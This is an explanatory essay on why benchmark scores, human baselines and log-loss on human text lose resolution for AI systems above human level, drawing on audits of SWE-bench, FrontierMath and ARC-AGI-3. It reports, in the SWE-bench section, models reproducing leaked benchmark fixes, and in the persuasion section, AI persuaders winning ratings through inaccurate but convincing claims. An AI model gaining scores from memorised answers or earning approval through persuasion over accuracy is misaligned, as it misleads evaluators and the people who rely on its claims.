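# Why comparison with human performance and log-loss on human text stop distinguishing AI systems above human level

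## The claim, and what it means to measure a system above human level

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a system's attempts at them. Researchers give the same benchmark to many systems and compare the scores, much as schools compare pupils by a standardized test. Benchmark results have affected interest and funding across the field. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), John Pavlus recalls a 1987 speech-transcription benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA, on which the most advanced AI of the day could not beat plain statistical methods. The result contributed to a 25-year shortage of interest and funding. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and interest returned.

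Most such measures depend on people in some way. Experts write the answers that count as right, and test authors often publish human scores beside the machines' scores. Developers also score language models, the systems behind chatbots, on how well they predict text that people wrote. This dependence matters little until the machines do better than people.

### What Genewein and colleagues claim

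*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, examines how AI might continue to develop after it reaches human level. Its closing research agenda states, under the heading "Benchmarking ASI", that comparison with human performance "will not produce useful signal to quantitatively distinguish superhuman AIs and AI innovations". The report counts log-loss on human-made datasets, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as this kind of comparison. It adds that if nobody can measure progress in capability well, forecasting models that extrapolate from that progress become less certain.

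Genewein and colleagues list this claim as an agenda item, without a proof or experiment. Another passage of their report suggests a milder reading. In discussing the "Evaluation Problem", the danger that poor tests will hold back or distort AI development, they write that above human level comparison with human solutions is no longer possible, "or at least not at the required bandwidth". If comparison is impossible, human experts have nothing to contribute, but if the problem is bandwidth, they can still check a superhuman system's work, only too slowly and expensively to do it for every new model. Much of the disagreement over the claim is about which of these holds for a given kind of task.

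The claim is about human-referenced measures, meaning any measure that depends on people for its comparison score, correct answers, unit or text. It does not rule out every way of measuring superhuman systems. The paper lists candidate methods, including competition between systems, which is how people already rate chess engines that no human can beat.

The words "and AI innovations" extend the claim to individual changes, such as a new training method that a developer tries and wants to evaluate. The gain from one such change is usually far smaller than the gap between two generations of models, so a test can become too imprecise to judge innovations while it still separates last year's systems from this year's.

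### Where the human bar stands

Writers use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) loosely. Genewein and colleagues informally define an AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and an ASI as one that surpasses large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. A system that matches but does not exceed expert level across a broad range of tasks would fall between the two.

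To illustrate the second meaning, the paper describes tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. An ASI would reliably outdo them in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 cut-off is needed because human performance improves with better tools. Without it, humans could in theory match an ASI on any task by first building one and then giving it the task. The paper also discusses calling a system an ASI when adding a large group of humans to it would no longer improve its results. It does not adopt that definition, partly because it might set a much higher bar.

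This bar is hypothetical as a test condition, because nobody will commission a hundred thousand person-years of work (ten thousand people for ten years) to obtain a comparison score. In practice, "superhuman" has to mean better than the best human or human group named in the comparison, on the task named. Today's models are already superhuman in many respects by this standard, as Genewein and colleagues note, so the measuring problem can arise on particular tasks long before anyone builds an ASI.

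Behind the informal meanings stands a formal one, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the fourteen authors, published in 2007. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments weigh more than complicated ones. Nobody can calculate the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general procedure finds K. Genewein and colleagues use it as a guide to what they mean by intelligence and say that they do not intend it literally. It does settle one thing, though. No human appears in the formula, and the scale carries on past human level without a break. Two systems far above every human could have quite different scores.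 The difficulty that the claim describes lies in the instruments.

### The parts of a test

Suppose a team of chemists writes 200 questions. Twenty chemists with doctorates take the test without books or internet access, and on average they get 140 right. Their 70% is the human baseline, the score that a stated group of people gets under stated conditions. A different group, or the same group with a library and a week to work, would have got a different score. The answer key is the list of answers that the team counts as correct. For a programming benchmark, the key may instead be a set of automatic checks that the program has to pass.

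Now two AI systems take the test, and one gets 190 right and the other 192. A fresh set of 200 questions of the same kind could easily reverse their order. A measure's resolution is the smallest difference in ability it can reliably detect, and a gap of two questions is too small for this test to resolve. A test is saturated when the best systems all score so near the practical maximum that their scores cannot be statistically distinguished. Genewein and colleagues see several well-known benchmarks saturating quickly, among them GPQA for expert-level science, SWE-bench for software engineering and FrontierMath for advanced mathematics. Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski build benchmarks at Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath. In its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, they discuss why saturation is less alarming than it seems and how AI can speed up the making of new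 tests.

Log-loss works without questions. A language model reads a text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The log-loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came:

log-loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token n, given all tokens before it)

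with N the number of tokens in the text. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that token costs −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. At 0.9 the cost falls to 0.11. At 0.01 it rises to 4.61, so confident mistakes are expensive. A text of two tokens, predicted at 0.5 and 0.9, has a log-loss of 0.40. Lower is better.

Some developers report perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the log-loss. A log-loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, meaning the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Both measures contain the same information and always rank models in the same order, so they have the same limitations.

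OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a policy statement from late 2026, calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes it, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for shared capability thresholds. OpenAI has also decided to publish its own perplexity progress over time. The thresholds are meant to support limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so perplexity would have to keep distinguishing systems above human level, where Genewein and colleagues expect log-loss on human data to stop doing so. How directly the two positions conflict depends on the text used to measure perplexity. The claim by Genewein and colleagues applies to ordinary human writing, but it doesn't clearly apply to something like machine-generated, machine-checked proofs.

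### Four ways in which people enter a measure

The claim covers exam scores and log-loss in one sentence, though they depend on people in different ways and can break down separately.

Human performance may serve as the score to beat, as the chemists' 70% does in the chemistry example. Once two systems score 85% and 92%, both are above that baseline, and measuring the chemists more carefully won't show which system is better at chemistry. The test questions may still distinguish the systems, since there is room left between 92% and 100%. It would therefore be wrong to claim that passing the human baseline by itself exhausts a test.

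The answer key usually comes from people too. Suppose the chemists got 6 of their 200 answers wrong. A system that answers every question correctly then scores 194, or 97%, while a weaker one that shares the chemists' misconceptions on those six can score higher. Such errors hardly matter when the best system gets half the questions right, but they decide the ranking when all the leading systems are near the top. A more serious limit is that nobody can write a key for a question if no chemist can answer it or recognise a correct answer.

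Human working time can also serve as the unit of measurement. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A horizon of eight hours at 50% means that the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Unlike an exam, this scale has no maximum score. But somebody has to estimate how long people need, ideally by paying them to do the tasks, which becomes slow and expensive when the tasks take months. A task that no person or team could finish has no length in human hours.

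Log-loss on human text depends on people because they wrote the text the model must predict, even though the calculation includes no baseline and its unit has nothing to do with human labour. A model scores well by predicting what a person wrote next, including mistakes. If a student's proof goes wrong at the fourth line, the model that assigned the highest probability to that wrong line has the lowest loss on it. Knowing the correct line helps only to the extent that it helps predict what the student would write. Beyond some point, then, a model may get better at chemistry or mathematics without getting better at predicting what chemists and mathematicians write. Where that point lies is an empirical question, and the case for including log-loss in the claim depends on the answer.

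Real measures often combine these roles. A time-horizon study needs data on how long people take to do the tasks, and a check, usually written by people, of whether the system succeeded. Automating the check removes the need for people to judge success, but the study still depends on the human timings.

### Above human level, better, and by how much

If two chess engines each beat the world champion in every game, both are clearly above human level. But the games don't show which engine is stronger, because the champion's record against both is the same. A match between the engines could settle that. Measuring how much stronger the winner is would also require a scale on which differences in strength are meaningful.

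The claim by Genewein and colleagues is about how systems above human level rank and how far apart they are, which is what "quantitatively distinguish" means here. A fairly measured human baseline is still the natural way to show that a system has passed human level. A headline that AI has overtaken doctors at reading some kind of scan can therefore be sound even if the claim is true.

Distance is the most demanding of the three. On a test with 200 questions, moving from 50% to 55% and moving from 90% to 95% both mean ten more right answers, but the first removes a tenth of the errors and the second removes half. The percentages alone don't show which is the bigger step in ability. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay from Notes from the Circus, objects on these grounds to plotting intelligence on a line at all. It argues that a phrase used by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "linearly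 increasing intelligence", has meaning only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, which it says nobody has shown. The essay also notes that in 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence, for the purpose of discussing the new intelligence tests, as whatever the tests test.

This is a good objection to claims such as "twice as intelligent". It is weaker against a ranking, which does not require equal steps. It also does not rule out measuring distances in concrete terms, such as how often one system beats another or how much computing power each needs to solve the same problem. Forecasters need distances of some kind to extrapolate from past progress, so the objection matters more to them than to someone choosing between two products.

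### One task, or nearly all of them

Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, from their definition of ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain. The distinction between single-domain and general systems matters just as much for measurement. In Go, the rules determine who has won, however strong the players are, and no human judge has to understand the moves. The claim therefore applies least to tasks like Go.

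General ability is also hard to compare because systems have different strengths, so their ranking can depend on how subjects are weighted. If one system scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in biology, and another scores 60 and 90, they tie with equal weights. If mathematics counts for 70%, the first leads by 81 to 69, but giving biology that weight would be equally justified and would reverse the result. The Legg-Hutter score weights each environment by its simplicity, but no practical test can use it, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that agents with similar scores may still have very different strengths.

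*Beyond the Turing test*, an announcement from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, introduces a *Science* article in which Umang Bhatt and his co-authors propose judging whether a system has the right profile of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, instead of ranking it on a single scale that extends beyond human level. That is probably the more useful question for someone about to deploy a system. But the system may exceed human level on any ability in the profile, and measuring that ability still requires a test that works above human level.

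Genewein and colleagues want to go beyond a profile to a finite, practical benchmark that measures general superhuman intelligence rather than performance on isolated tasks. They call its design an unsolved problem. *What comes after AGI?*, a November essay by the report's first author (Genewein, 2026), describes the regime beyond AGI as shifting from philosophical speculation towards "empirical research and governance questions". Empirical research on such systems will need some way of telling them apart.

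## How a test score stops separating systems near its maximum

Suppose two systems take a test of 500 questions. One makes ten mistakes and scores 98%, and the other makes five and scores 99%. Whether this reflects a difference in ability depends on how much both scores would change on a new set of 500 questions of the same kind.

The usual measure of that movement is the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. It is 0.63 percentage points for one system and 0.44 for the other. The standard error of the gap between them is √(0.63² + 0.44²) = 0.77 points, so the one-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors wide. Researchers conventionally require 1.96, because equally good systems would produce a gap that wide only about one time in twenty. With the same percentages, the test would need about 1,130 questions for the gap to reach 1.96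 standard errors.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Two systems often fail on the same questions, which makes the gap between their scores more reliable than the formula suggests. Comparing their answers question by question can therefore recover some of the signal from a saturated test. Groups of related questions make the gap less reliable, because a system that misreads a passage may miss all ten questions about it.

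A perfect score only sets an upper limit on a system's error rate. A system that answers all 500 questions on a test correctly could still have a true error rate of up to 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Two systems with perfect scores tie, even if one would make ten times as many mistakes as the other over a hundred thousand questions.

### Why differences in ability shrink near the top

High scores are uninformative because large differences in ability produce very small differences in score near the top of a test. Random noise does not explain this, since it is smaller there than in the middle of the range. If two systems score 50% and 51% on a 500-question test, the standard error of the gap is 3.2 points, so the one-point gap is only a third of a standard error.

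An item response model makes this precise. It is a statistical model, long familiar from human exams, that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions on one scale. In the simplest logistic version, a system with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When a system's ability equals a question's difficulty, its probability of answering correctly is 50%. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%. If the probability is already 98%, one more unit raises it only to 99.3%. The same improvement in ability adds 23 percentage points to the score in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

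The systems that scored 98% and 99% are 0.70 units apart on this scale. On questions hard enough that the weaker system got half right, the stronger would get 67%. Separating the two at the conventional threshold would take about 64 questions of that difficulty, compared with 1,130 of the easy ones.

Statisticians call each question's contribution to the ability estimate its information, which in this model is p(1−p). Information falls from 0.25 at a score of 50% to 0.0099 at 99%, a drop of about 25 times. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so with 500 questions it is 0.09 units at 50% and 0.45 units at 99%.

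The formula is symmetrical, so a test on which every system scores 1% is as uninformative as one on which they all score 99%. A question yields at least half its maximum information only when a system's chance of answering it lies between about 15% and 85%. This range covers 3.5 units of ability, which a rapidly improving field will soon cross.

Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so they stop separating systems gradually. If 480 of the 500 questions have become trivial for the leading systems, the other 20 decide the ranking, and the benchmark is in effect a 20-question test. The model also assumes a single ability and, in this version, that all questions separate strong from weak systems equally well. Neither assumption holds exactly, but forecasters still use models of this family for benchmark stitching, which puts several tests on one scale.

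### Errors in the answer key

Leading systems disproportionately miss questions that are very hard or have a wrong answer in the key. As systems solve the hard ones, the faulty ones make up a growing share of those they still miss.

As in the chemistry example, errors in an answer key lower the practical maximum and raise the score of a system that shares the key writers' misconceptions. A system may also reproduce the wrong answers because its training text included the key.

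SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had both faulty answer keys and leaked ones. Each task comes from a reported issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A system must change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. OpenAI introduced the set in 2024 after experienced engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version, three engineers per task, to remove faulty ones. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

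OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that the description did not require. One task's tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work the description did not ask for. One of these tasks described only one of three bugs, but its tests covered all three.

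The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them, and such tasks are the likeliest to be broken. The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI left 362 tasks unaudited. If no system could pass those 82, the maximum score would be about 84%, three points above the best score at the time.

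But some systems passed flawed tasks. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning identified the software release that had introduced the parameter. Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months.

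OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, over 15 turns and with varied prompts. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. This is good evidence that developers had trained them on parts of the benchmark. It doesn't show how many points each model gained, so nobody can use it to correct the ranking. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

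OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected and ran the code, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks were broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers looked at each task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter did not flag, so this audit could also have missed faults.

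Some of the faulty tests reject correct work, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose weak checking as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the top score of 80.3% must include at least 7.7 points from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it must include at least 14.4. A developer who reads such a score as a measure of programming ability is partly counting incomplete fixes or lucky guesses about what an unclear description meant.

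Mathematics benchmarks can also contain many errors, even though problems with definite answers leave less room for argument. FrontierMath consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and planned a human review. The corrected set appeared on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed seven.

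According to Digital Applied (2026), a trade blog, Epoch regards the original error rate as comparable to those of other major machine-learning benchmarks such as ImageNet. Even if so, an error rate of this size matters far more once systems can solve nearly all the problems that have no errors. The review also bears on whether people can still check the work of very capable systems. Expert vetting had missed many of these errors, and an AI-assisted search found them for people to examine. This fits the milder reading of the claim by Genewein and colleagues, in which people can still check the work but are too slow without help.

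### How many benchmarks have saturated

Three audits of prominent benchmarks can't show how common the problem is. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give the broadest count in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which examines 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They started from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, added widely cited benchmark papers, and kept benchmarks with clear scoring rules and usable public leaderboards. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's properties, and the analysis used 14 properties that might relate to saturation.

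Saturation differs from stagnation, in which the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable but still low. In a case of stagnation, a new kind of model could separate the scores again.

To put a number on saturation, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, divide the gap by its standard error, and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = e^(−R²)

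The standard error is calculated as in the 500-question example, except that √n replaces the number of questions, n, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. An index near 1 means that the differences among the top five scores are within the noise. The researchers call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high saturation.

Suppose the best system scores 99% and the fifth-best 98% on 500 questions. The index is then 0.93, which is classed as very high saturation. Using n instead of √n would lower it to 0.18, which the same scheme classes as low. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the two versions across their benchmarks, the order from least to most saturated hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore much more reliable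 than any count of saturated benchmarks.

The researchers count 29 of 60 tests as having high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high group. This count is also approximate because they use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the index can be high wherever the top scores are close together, even far below the maximum. Five systems between 45% and 50% on a 500-question test would get an index of 0.89, although the best of them fails half the questions. Some of the 29 may therefore be tests on which scores have stalled below the maximum.

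Of the properties they recorded, age and size were the most consistently linked to saturation. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, although this simple comparison was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index even when the scores stay the same. The result is therefore consistent with the arithmetic of standard errors but isn't independent evidence for it.

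Several popular safeguards made no clear difference:

- **Private questions.** Benchmarks with hidden test sets were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, however, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit.
- **Open-ended answers.** The 31 benchmarks that ask for free responses did no better than the 28 with fixed options.
- **Several languages.** Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49 for English-only ones.
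- **Varied wording.** Benchmarks that generate questions from templates did not differ significantly from those that don't.

Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for age. Benchmarks with documented faults were also more saturated, but they were older too, so the data can't show whether the faults caused the saturation or whether people have had longer to find faults in old tests.

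Expert curation was the only design choice that seemed to slow saturation. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, as one that had lasted despite long exposure. They caution that age still complicates the comparison. FrontierMath is also expert-written, and what happened to both benchmarks in 2026 suggests that any protection can be brief.

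### Human level and the ceiling are different points

Akhtar and colleagues reject the common practice of calling a benchmark saturated once systems reach human level. They object that human baselines are often missing or measured inconsistently and, more importantly, that systems may still differ measurably above that level. For example, the two systems that beat the chemists scored 85% and 92% on 200 questions, a difference of 2.2 standard errors, which is enough for the test to separate them.

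A test with a human-written key can rank superhuman systems as long as some of them miss sound questions, which limits the claim by Genewein and colleagues. The room for this depends on how far the human baseline is below the practical maximum. That gap might be 25 or 30 points for a hard science exam, but there is almost none when test designers deliberately choose tasks that people can do.

The ARC-AGI series belongs to the latter kind. Its puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and between them solved every task. ARC-AGI-2 includes only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved, out of two to ten who tried each. A benchmark like this can show that a system has caught up with people, but it leaves little room for scores above theirs.

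Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation may also mean that systems have mastered the task. If a benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined skill, many systems scoring near 100% is a sign of success, and losing the ranking matters little. The loss matters when scores bunch together because the test is too small, too shallow or too full of errors to show the remaining differences between systems.

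### How quickly recent tests filled up

A test can also fail to separate the leading systems when they answer too few problems correctly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% in October 2025 on the 48 non-public problems. It solved one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead that was not statistically significant. Faulty answer keys mattered at these low scores too. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* noted that two of the problems had issues that affected earlier scores, which is more problems than GPT-5 Pro led by.

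By September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra and described the tier as saturated. That score and GPT-5 Pro's earlier one come from different editions of the test. If all six problems GPT-5 Pro solved were sound, it solved about a fifth of the sound problems, so its score probably understates what systems could do at the time. Even so, the best score rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in less than a year.

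The corrected Tier 4 has only 43 problems, two of them public. A system that misses one of the 41 private problems scores 97.6%, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 87% to above 99.9%. A later system could be much better at this kind of mathematics but could solve at most one more problem here.

ARC-AGI moved at a similar pace. In December 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the series, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the best verified score of any commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, at 37.6%. The winner of its open competition, which had 1,455 teams, scored 24%. Both scores were in the range where a test is most informative.

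In March 2026 the foundation released the test's successor, which replaces static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A system has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. Human testers could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline results for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

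The difference lies in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning state from one request to the next, and uses compaction, which condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested Astra under both at six levels of reasoning effort:

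| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns use the same games. With the Standard harness, scores range over 45 points and rise steadily from low effort to max, so the test still measures the benefit of extra reasoning. In the other column, all six scores are within about three points of each other, and "high" scores higher than "max". Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated therefore depends on both the harness and the model.

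OpenAI had seen the same effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better once it could retain its reasoning and use compaction. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first.

Comparing scores across harnesses can easily exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. The Standard results rank different developers' models more fairly because every model works under the same conditions. But someone who plans to use Astra with its own memory features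 has good reason to care about the 99.9% score, which leaves almost no room for a stronger system to score higher.

ARC Prize also recorded the number of actions each system took, which the percentages leave out. Astra was run with the Provider Adapter harness at max effort. On 96% of levels, it took fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and it took 51.7% fewer per level on average. A later system that also completes nearly every game could still be distinguished by its action count, until it reaches the minimum each game's rules allow.

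## Why a human baseline cannot show how far above it a system is

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but a system that needed half as many actions as Astra would get nearly the same percentage. Astra's average of 51.7% fewer actions per level does show how far ahead it is, because anyone can count actions and the count keeps falling as players become more efficient.

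A human baseline is a single point on a scale, so it can show whether a system is above or below human level. Measuring how far above requires a scale that continues past that level.

Repeating the comparison many times helps only up to a limit. Suppose a system's chance of beating a person follows the same logistic formula that links a system's ability to a question's difficulty. A system seven units above the person wins 99.91% of contests, and one eight units above wins 99.97%. In a thousand contests, the weaker system would lose about once and the stronger one would probably never lose. Those results could not show which system was stronger, although the stronger one would beat the weaker 73% of the time in direct contests.

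### The baseline depends on who takes the test

The human baseline also depends on which people are measured. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured it for five groups of people doing the same persuasion task. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

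| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, 3 hours' live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' live practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

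The best human group's average effect was twice the worst's. The AI systems' own effect barely changed between comparisons, but it was about 2.7 times that of the random laypeople and only 1.4 times that of the coached debaters. Either ratio would be accurate to report. Some of the differences between the human groups may be due to chance. For example, the debaters who returned for coaching improved on their earlier results by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

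AI was ahead of every group. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, and the highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9. On this task, AI was therefore "superhuman" relative to the best individual in the comparison as well as the group averages.

The conditions set for the AI matter as much as those set for the people. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The unrestricted result is more useful for estimating how chatbots can affect public opinion, though the restricted one may be better for judging the quality of their arguments.

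Earlier claims of superhuman performance often rested on much weaker comparisons. Language models passed the published human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two tests of language understanding, years before chatbots became popular. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Tedeschi and colleagues objected that people and machines had often answered different sets of questions, and that the test creators disclosed little about who the people were or what they were paid. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 studies with human baselines and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences in performance reliably.

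*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reports on the chemical and biological abilities of AI models. Developers who follow it state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers who have no human baseline explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models. Better reporting defines the human baseline more precisely, but it can't show how far above that baseline a system is, so the provision for tests without a baseline may become the more useful part of the standard as systems improve.

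### What people can solve, check and rank

Suppose the chemists from the earlier example want to make their test harder. They can add questions that only one of them can answer, or bring in specialists from other fields. A system that gets every question right would then know more than any one of the people who wrote the test. But somebody still has to be able to supply or confirm the answer to each question.

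People can check solutions to more problems than they can solve. A mathematician may follow a proof that she could never have found, and anyone can confirm a solution to a hard Sudoku in a minute. For work of this kind, people can still reliably evaluate systems above human level. Checking takes longer as the work gets longer and more technical, which is the bandwidth problem in the milder reading of Genewein and colleagues' claim.

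Deciding which of two answers is better is harder than checking that each is sound. A doctor who reads two treatment plans, both better than the one she would have written, may see that both are sound. But which is better could depend on a drug interaction that she would have overlooked in writing her own plan. If she also overlooks it in reading these, her preference between them will be close to random.

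A nearly random preference still contains some information. If graders choose the better of two works 75% of the time, about 15 independent comparisons are enough to distinguish their preference from chance at the conventional significance threshold. At 52%, it takes about 2,400. A developer could in principle buy that many judgments, but not for every small change to a model.

Collecting more judgments doesn't correct a bias that the graders share. If they prefer longer answers and the weaker system writes longer ones, adding another thousand graders will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

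Hackenburg and colleagues found something close to this in the conversations they studied. The number of checkable claims a persuader made accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect across the human and AI conditions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up". People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

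These people were paid survey participants in a short chat, and nobody had asked them to check facts. Experts with time and reference material would surely do better. Still, the result is a reason for caution about rating AI systems by asking people which answer they found more convincing. A system can earn a higher rating by being more persuasive, and its persuasiveness may improve faster than its accuracy.

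### Human working time as a scale

The main attempt to build a scale from a human unit is the time horizon that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates as it tests new systems, explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, and has each system attempt the tasks. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. A simple form of the curve is

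p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the system's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the system succeeds half the time.

A system with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 succeeds on 65% of tasks that take a person six hours and 35% of tasks that take a person 24 hours. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the system works on them, which may be minutes.

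The formula is the item response model again, with the logarithm of human time in place of a difficulty estimated from the systems' own results. Its advantage over a human baseline is that people only have to finish the task, however slowly, rather than match the system. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists readings from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A percentage score could not show this range, which is more than a thousandfold.

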